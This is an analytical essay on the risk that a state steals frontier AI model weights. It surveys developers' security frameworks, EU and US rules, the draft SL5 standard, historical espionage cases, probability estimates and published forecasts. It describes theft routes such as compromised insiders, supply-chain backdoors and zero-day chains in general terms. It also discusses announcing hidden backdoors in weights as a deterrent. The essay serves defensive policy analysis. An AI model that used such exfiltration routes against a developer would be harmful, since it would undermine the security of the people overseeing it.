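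Anthropic has been the most specific about which attackers it plans for. It groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls that include limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic's policy at the time was to judge its security by whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers".

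Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard. The old version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. ASL-3 is therefore weaker than the similarly named SL3 from RAND, which is meant to cover insiders. ASL-3 would not cover an engineer recruited by an intelligence service, as Klaus Fuchs was. It is also debatable whether "insiders" includes employees of a cloud company that hosts the weights.

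The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level unilaterally. Earlier versions were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

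Anthropic (2026) said in February that some of the higher requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action, and cited RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new version contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself.

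The objection is fair about releases, but Anthropic's security plans are more concrete. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of its internal systems, and it publishes its progress. It can also move its own deadlines. In May 2026 it postponed a test of isolated networks from 15 May to 30 September, saying other security work would do more good. Anthropic describes its models as highly protected against "most attackers" but says it cannot guarantee a specific level of protection against future ones.

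Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 covers neither insiders nor states, so a model that could help build a weapon might have no protection designed to withstand either. Google DeepMind presents the levels as recommendations for the whole field and says its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

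The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists types of control, such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. It does not name the class of attacker they should stop, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was aiming for roughly SL3 or SL4. For models with "critical" capabilities, it requires OpenAI to halt development until the company has worked out what security they need. OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

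None of the three companies claims in these documents that it could withstand a top-priority state operation. All three also leave themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. That makes commercial sense, but a state can seek out the company with the weakest security.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others they expect. A company that expects state attackers therefore has to plan for them, but the code doesn't require a particular RAND level. It exempts a model from the security commitment if a more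 capable one is already free to download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. A developer that discovers a theft of weights must report it within five days.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure weights they have not released. They must follow the framework, but they largely choose what it contains. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company therefore might not have to tell California that a foreign state had copied its weights.

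New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal framework in which any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt. That would be a clear improvement on California's definition, because the harm from a stolen model may come months later or never be traceable to the theft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers should protect their whole development environment against insiders and outsiders, and publish a general description of how they do it.

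### The draft SL5 standard

In March 2025 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force started designing a system that could meet SL5, RAND's highest security level. The group had about 40 members that May (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). A year after its founding, its technical track alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March 2026, concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

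The draft puts research, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", which run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. Researchers elsewhere on the network can use a model without getting a copy of its weights. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose it.

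The public could not use a model on this network. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model might be worth more doing research inside the company than serving customers. Once the developer wants to sell access to that model, it needs another way to protect the weights. RAND suggested special hardware that could run a model but never release its weights, but knew of no existing version.

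Some of the necessary technology is missing, even for models used only internally. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights when an attacker controls the rest of the server or has physical possession of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor to protect the weights, and the threat models for commercial chips leave out physical attacks. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data, or secure long-distance links against a state. If the links are unsafe, developers may be unable to train one model across several distant sites, because large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

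Anthropic's experience suggests that isolation is difficult but not hopeless. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security such networks would need.

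Timing is a bigger problem. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, which is when it recommends SL4 for the industry. Anthropic's own hardening target is several months later, and the task force's earliest date for SL5 is 2028.

### Help from the US government

American agencies mainly offer developers advice. In April 2024 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with agencies from allied countries, published guidance on running AI systems securely. It recommends storing weights in an isolated place and hardening the software that can reach them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the general catalogue of security controls that the SL5 draft builds on. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary standards specifically for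 frontier developers. The standards would have three levels, with the upper two based on SL4 and SL5.

A company will probably need more than advice from the government to reach SL4 or SL5. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, and suggest that companies might gain access to government vetting through classified contracts or new laws. The NSA also certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft. Only the government and its contractors can get these devices or use the Trusted Foundry programme for making secure chips.

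Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. The case for public money is that a stolen model could harm many people who are not the developer's customers, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked public-private partnerships for this purpose as their sixth most important priority. Their fourth was hardware that protects weights while a model is running.

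Their first priority is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence could help even a company with weak defences, but China continued commercial hacking after agreeing with the United States in 2015 not to do it.

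## The argument that a determined state would get the weights

The argument has four premises:

1. States that persist usually obtain the technology they want.
2. AI companies guard model weights no better than earlier owners guarded technologies that they lost.
3. At least one state wants the weights enough to mount a top-priority operation, even though it can distil American models and build its own.
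4. Stolen weights would still be useful when they arrived.

All four have to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 41%.

### Do persistent states usually succeed?

The table scores 12 of the technologies discussed so far, with 1 for full acquisition and ½ for partial acquisition. "Used" means that the state put the technology into regular service or production, and the delay runs from acquisition to first use. The table leaves out thefts in which no state is known to have ordered or received the secret, such as Linwei Ding's. It also leaves out Germany's failure to get the atomic bomb, because Germany was not a determined state in that case.

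| Technology | State | Main channel | Acquired | Delay | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb | Soviet Union | Insiders | 1 | 4 years | Yes |
| Gas centrifuge | Pakistan | Insider | 1 | About 3 years | Yes |
| Gas centrifuge | Libya | Purchase | 1 | – | No |
| US Navy cipher material | Soviet Union | Insiders | 1 | Months or less | Yes |
| F-18 radar | Soviet Union | Spies and other collectors | 1 | Unknown | Yes |
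| One-megabit memory chip | East Germany | Informants | 1 | – | Prototype only |
| Titanium dioxide process | China | Former insiders | 1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fighter engine | China | Purchase | ½ | Nearly 30 years | Yes |
| EUV lithography | China | Hiring | ½ | – | Prototype only |
| F-35 design | China | Intrusion | ½ | Unknown | Unknown |
| Supercomputer | Soviet Union | Several | 0 | – | No |
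| GE's composite fan blades | China | Insider | 0 | – | No |

The states score 8.5 out of 12 for acquisition, or 71%. They are known to have used five of the 12 technologies, or 42%.

Four rows are especially doubtful. The value of the F-18 documents is the Soviets' own estimate. The Navy's cipher material was closer to a set of keys than a technology. It is unclear how much of the F-35's design the intruders got. The GE case was one approach to one engineer, not a long campaign. Dropping these four rows barely changes the acquisition score, which becomes 6 out of 8, or 75%. The score depends more on how partial acquisitions are counted. Across all 12 rows, it is 58% if they count as failures and 83% if they count as successes.

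A list of well-known thefts may contain too few failures. If each of the two complete failures in the table stood for five similar ones, the acquisition rate would fall to about 43%. Court records have the opposite bias, toward too many failures, yet Kao and Tadepalli still found a success rate of 77%, although most of their cases did not involve a state. Saying that theft "usually" works may be a little strong, but "about half the time or more" seems safe.

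The lower score for use is less reassuring for an AI company than it looks. Libya, East Germany and China struggled because they could not make precise parts in quantity. Someone who steals model weights needs chips to run them, but doesn't have to manufacture anything.

### Are weights better guarded than earlier secrets?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale that is meant to stop criminal groups but not states. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is fair, because outsiders can't see most of a company's controls. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic described state attackers who use new chains of zero-days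 as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer could withstand them.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, thinks the software used in machine learning is less secure than most. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he says that nobody usually audits the firmware of AI chips, and that the documentation of some common tools warns against using them where security matters. He also describes the SolarWinds operation, in which a Russian espionage group hid a backdoor in a software supplier's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The group then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention, including some with good security, such as Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security company FireEye, and went undetected for about 14 months.

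Weights have one advantage over a bomb design in that few people need a copy. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading American developer worked with the weights in late 2024. It also assumed that about 0.5% of staff with privileged access were passing secrets to a rival, a rate based roughly on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include a spy, while a group of 20, the most people RAND's SL3 allows to copy the weights, would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

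A company that limits access this strictly could guard against insiders much better than Los Alamos did. It would still have to stop intruders, and an employee who can't copy the weights may be able to let an intruder in. The NSA and CIA had more experience protecting secrets than any AI company, and both lost hacking tools.

The second premise is therefore probably true now, but it may not remain so. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that developers have begun recruiting from American intelligence agencies. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on state espionage, told the press that big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries.

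### Does any state want the weights enough?

The best public evidence of a motive is an allegation by the NSA, CISA and FBI that Chinese companies have distilled AI models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

Intelligence agencies may have another reason to want the weights. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A foreign agency that wants to read other countries' messages would be very interested in a model that can make such discoveries, even if its own country has a good chatbot.

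But distillation also makes theft less urgent. If China used one of its few top-priority operations to get a model that its own companies might match in three months, it would have fewer left for military targets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI to become the first priority of every intelligence agency, but even he did not think China had reached that point when he published the essays Situational Awareness in 2024.

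This objection would be stronger if companies had better security. SL3 is not designed to stop even a standard state operation, and more than 100 of those happen worldwide each year, according to Dean's summary of RAND's scale. While companies remain at SL3, a state only has to want the weights about as much as the other things it routinely spies on, so they don't have to be a top priority. The third premise becomes essential once companies reach SL4.

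### Would stolen weights still be useful?

A state with enough chips could be running a stolen model within weeks. How long the model remained better than freely available ones would depend on when it was stolen.

Suppose copying takes two months, the period Dean uses to define his security levels, and an open-weight model catches up three months after a closed model's release. A thief who starts on release day gets only a one-month advantage. If the developer finishes the model six months before releasing it and the thief starts copying then, the advantage lasts seven months.

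Nevo accepts that stolen weights lose value in a competition between countries, though he thinks a thief could still end up years ahead of where it would have been. He worries more about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible remains dangerous after its developer has built a better one. That is true, but if an open-weight model with the same ability appears three months later, the theft has brought the danger forward by only three months. His argument is strongest for abilities that developers of open-weight models can't reproduce or choose not to release.

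Banerjee suggests that a state might get only one chance to steal the weights, because the developer would tighten its security after discovering a theft. A state that believed this would wait for a model worth the risk, such as one that could automate much of AI research, so the theft would come later but do more damage.

### What experts think companies should aim for

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call "superpower-proof" security implausible. They want companies to defend against well-resourced terrorists and against employees who would leak weights for ideological reasons. Stopping the most capable states, they say, could take years of extreme focus and would mean moving researchers to an isolated site and excluding many of them. They write that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing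 them would send talent abroad.

They also have a strategic reason. They expect the major powers to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A project that no rival could see into or sabotage would upset that balance. They therefore consider some vulnerability to other states tolerable and think it may even be useful, but they consider a public release of dangerous weights much worse because nobody could reverse it.

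Their target is close to SL3, so the leading companies may nearly have reached it. But it is hard to separate the threat from terrorists entirely from the threat from states, because if a state steals the weights, terrorists could then steal them from the state, which may guard its copy badly.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls for much stronger security, including isolated data centres, secure government-style workplaces, intensive vetting and constant testing by the NSA. He argues that "this will only be possible with government help". He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China would probably still get the weights of a very advanced model if it made them its first priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

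He considers the slowdown acceptable because if security slowed American research by 10%, the country would keep most of its lead, whereas without security it would keep none. That comparison assumes that theft is certain. Suppose a theft would erase a developer's three-month lead. Slowing research by 10% loses 1.2 months of progress a year, so even perfect security saves more time than it loses only if the yearly chance of theft is above 40%. With a 12-month lead, the threshold falls to 10%. The argument is therefore much stronger for a company with a large private lead than for one whose rivals are close behind. This calculation leaves out the harm from misuse, which would favour more security.

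Nevo and his colleagues at RAND take a position between these two. Nevo calls protection against the best-resourced attackers "really, really hard", but RAND's levels let a company improve in stages, each of which shuts out more attackers. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also treats the problem as solvable, though reaching SL5 would take government involvement and perhaps five years of research. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect it to take years. The two sides disagree more about whether SL5 is worth pursuing than about how hard it is to reach.

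Another view is that chips and talent matter more than theft, because a thief who gets one model lacks the means to build the next and falls behind again. Aschenbrenner attributes a version of this view to opponents who think the United States would stay ahead after a leak because it is faster in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues provide some evidence for it, reporting a correlation above 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. They also expect a country's power to depend partly on how many AI chips it has.

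That seems right about long-term competition, unless the stolen model can do much of the research. Aschenbrenner replies that China might build data centres faster than the United States, in which case stolen weights could be enough to put China ahead. The view also hardly applies to misuse, because a group that wants help with one attack doesn't need to build the next model.

### An illustrative estimate

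To estimate the chance that, within two years, a state steals weights from at least one leading American developer and gains something important, we can multiply the chance that a state mounts a serious campaign, the chance that the campaign succeeds in that time, and the chance that the stolen weights are useful.

The inputs below are judgements. For the chance of a serious campaign, the low figure assumes that distillation satisfies most of the demand, and the high figure assumes that at least one state has already decided to try. For success, the middle figure is 50%, below the 71% in the table of technologies, because that table overrepresents famous successes and several of those thefts took longer than two years. The low figure for success assumes that companies quickly reach SL4 and strictly limit outgoing data, and the high figure assumes that they stay at SL3. For usefulness, the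 low figure assumes that the thief gets a model already on sale, and the high figure assumes that it gets an unreleased model.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this input is low | Result if only this input is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state mounts a serious campaign | 40% | 75% | 95% | 14% | 33% |
| It gets the weights within two years | 10% | 50% | 85% | 5% | 45% |
| The weights bring a useful gain | 30% | 70% | 90% | 11% | 34% |
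| **All three multiplied** | **1%** | **26%** | **73%** | | |

The middle estimate is about 25%, but the range, from 1% to 73%, is too wide for that figure to be quoted alone.

Varying the chance of success across its range changes the final estimate the most, from 5% to 45%. This is partly because that range is the widest, reflecting disagreement among RAND's experts about how well any defence works against a state. Companies can also do more about the chance of success than about any other input. Halving it from 50% to 25% would halve the final estimate to 13%.

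The chance of theft, whether or not the state gains from it, is the product of the first two inputs. Its middle figure is 38%.

### Published forecasts

Dean forecast that China would steal the leading American developer's best model in early 2027. That date hasn't arrived, but some other parts of the forecast can already be tested.

| Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Situation in early December 2026 |
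|---|---|
| The leading American developer reaches level 3 for weights by December 2026 | Reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 |
| China stays about six months behind until it steals the weights | The best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure |
| China starts to merge its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026 | Moonshot AI was still releasing its own models in November |

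The security forecast was roughly right, or slightly optimistic. The smaller gap between the countries weakens the reason for the theft, although Dean compared private models and Raschka compares public ones. There is also no public evidence of the national project that was supposed to make China more organised.

The theft may also come later than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's own publisher, found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 22 months from April 2025 to the theft in early 2027 would stretch to early 2028. But the 65% figure covers only 2025. A later outside count, *AI 2027 Tracker*, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and found that risks were appearing before the capabilities expected to cause them.

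Dean drew partly on polls at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 participants (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed. This shows a consensus among people who chose to attend a workshop on AI security, but the 78% is the share who agreed, not their estimate of the probability of theft.

Aschenbrenner predicted in mid-2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, and Chinese companies got close to the frontier, but it is still hard to tell whether he was right because a successful theft and an independent discovery can look the same from outside. *How did Leopold do?*, a review of his predictions, concludes that security is still about as inadequate as he described, but that he failed to foresee how much China would innovate on its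 own and how well open models would do.

In May 2026, users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, put the chance at 41% that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta would announce before 2027 that its weights had been stolen in a cyberattack. With less than four weeks left, none appears to have done so. One user pointed out that an intruder would have to succeed and take weights, not just other data, and the company would then have to admit it. The 41% therefore leaves out thefts that a company hides or never notices.

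State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed frontier model's complete weights from a leading developer. Since 2018, 33 of the report's 69 graded predictions have come true, but only two of the ten from 2025 did. The graded predictions cover subjects as different as drug discovery and video games, so their record is weak evidence of whether this one will come true.

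None of these forecasts gives a reliable probability. The forecasters agree that theft in the next few years is a serious possibility, but they read one another's work and the same RAND study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Policy if theft can only be delayed

Delaying a state matters more for weights than it did for the atomic bomb, because weights go out of date so quickly. A developer doesn't always have to keep the weights safe forever, so a defence can be judged by how many months it would add.

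A model that stays private for six months and then remains ahead for three has to be protected for nine months. The best protection should therefore go to unreleased models, especially those that speed up AI research. Unreleased models also have fewer users, so strict limits on outgoing data are easier to tolerate.

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows developers' safety plans, argues that a company can't wait until a dangerous model arrives to switch to SL5, because preparing for it probably takes at least a couple of years. It recommends starting with work that AI won't speed up much. That would include buildings and secure chips, while AI may later do much of the work of finding software flaws. The workshop polls also support an early start, since 15 of 27 participants rejected the idea that a government with a budget of more than $100 billion could bring a whole frontier project to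 SL5 in under six months.

Voluntary action probably won't be enough, because a company that accepts the cost alone falls behind its competitors. Seventeen of the 27 participants thought no company would reach SL5 without government help and either legal pressure or strong incentives. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers could do much more and should be required to. Requiring the same security of all leading developers would also keep a state from choosing the weakest one.

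Governments and companies also need to find out quickly when a theft has happened. Ten participants in a second workshop gave the US government, on average, a 47% chance of discovering a theft of weights within a month. An undiscovered theft is worse than a known one, because the developer may leave the same route open for its next model and the government may plan around a lead that no longer exists.

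Finally, some measures reduce the harm after a theft. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have. A state that believed them would hesitate to use a stolen model for anything important. Soviet engineers had a similar reason to distrust what their spies brought home after the CIA passed altered chips to Line X. Governments can also use the months gained through security to fix software flaws and screen DNA orders more carefully for dangerous sequences. These two measures would also reduce the harm from open-weight models, so they would be worth the money even if no state stole the weights.
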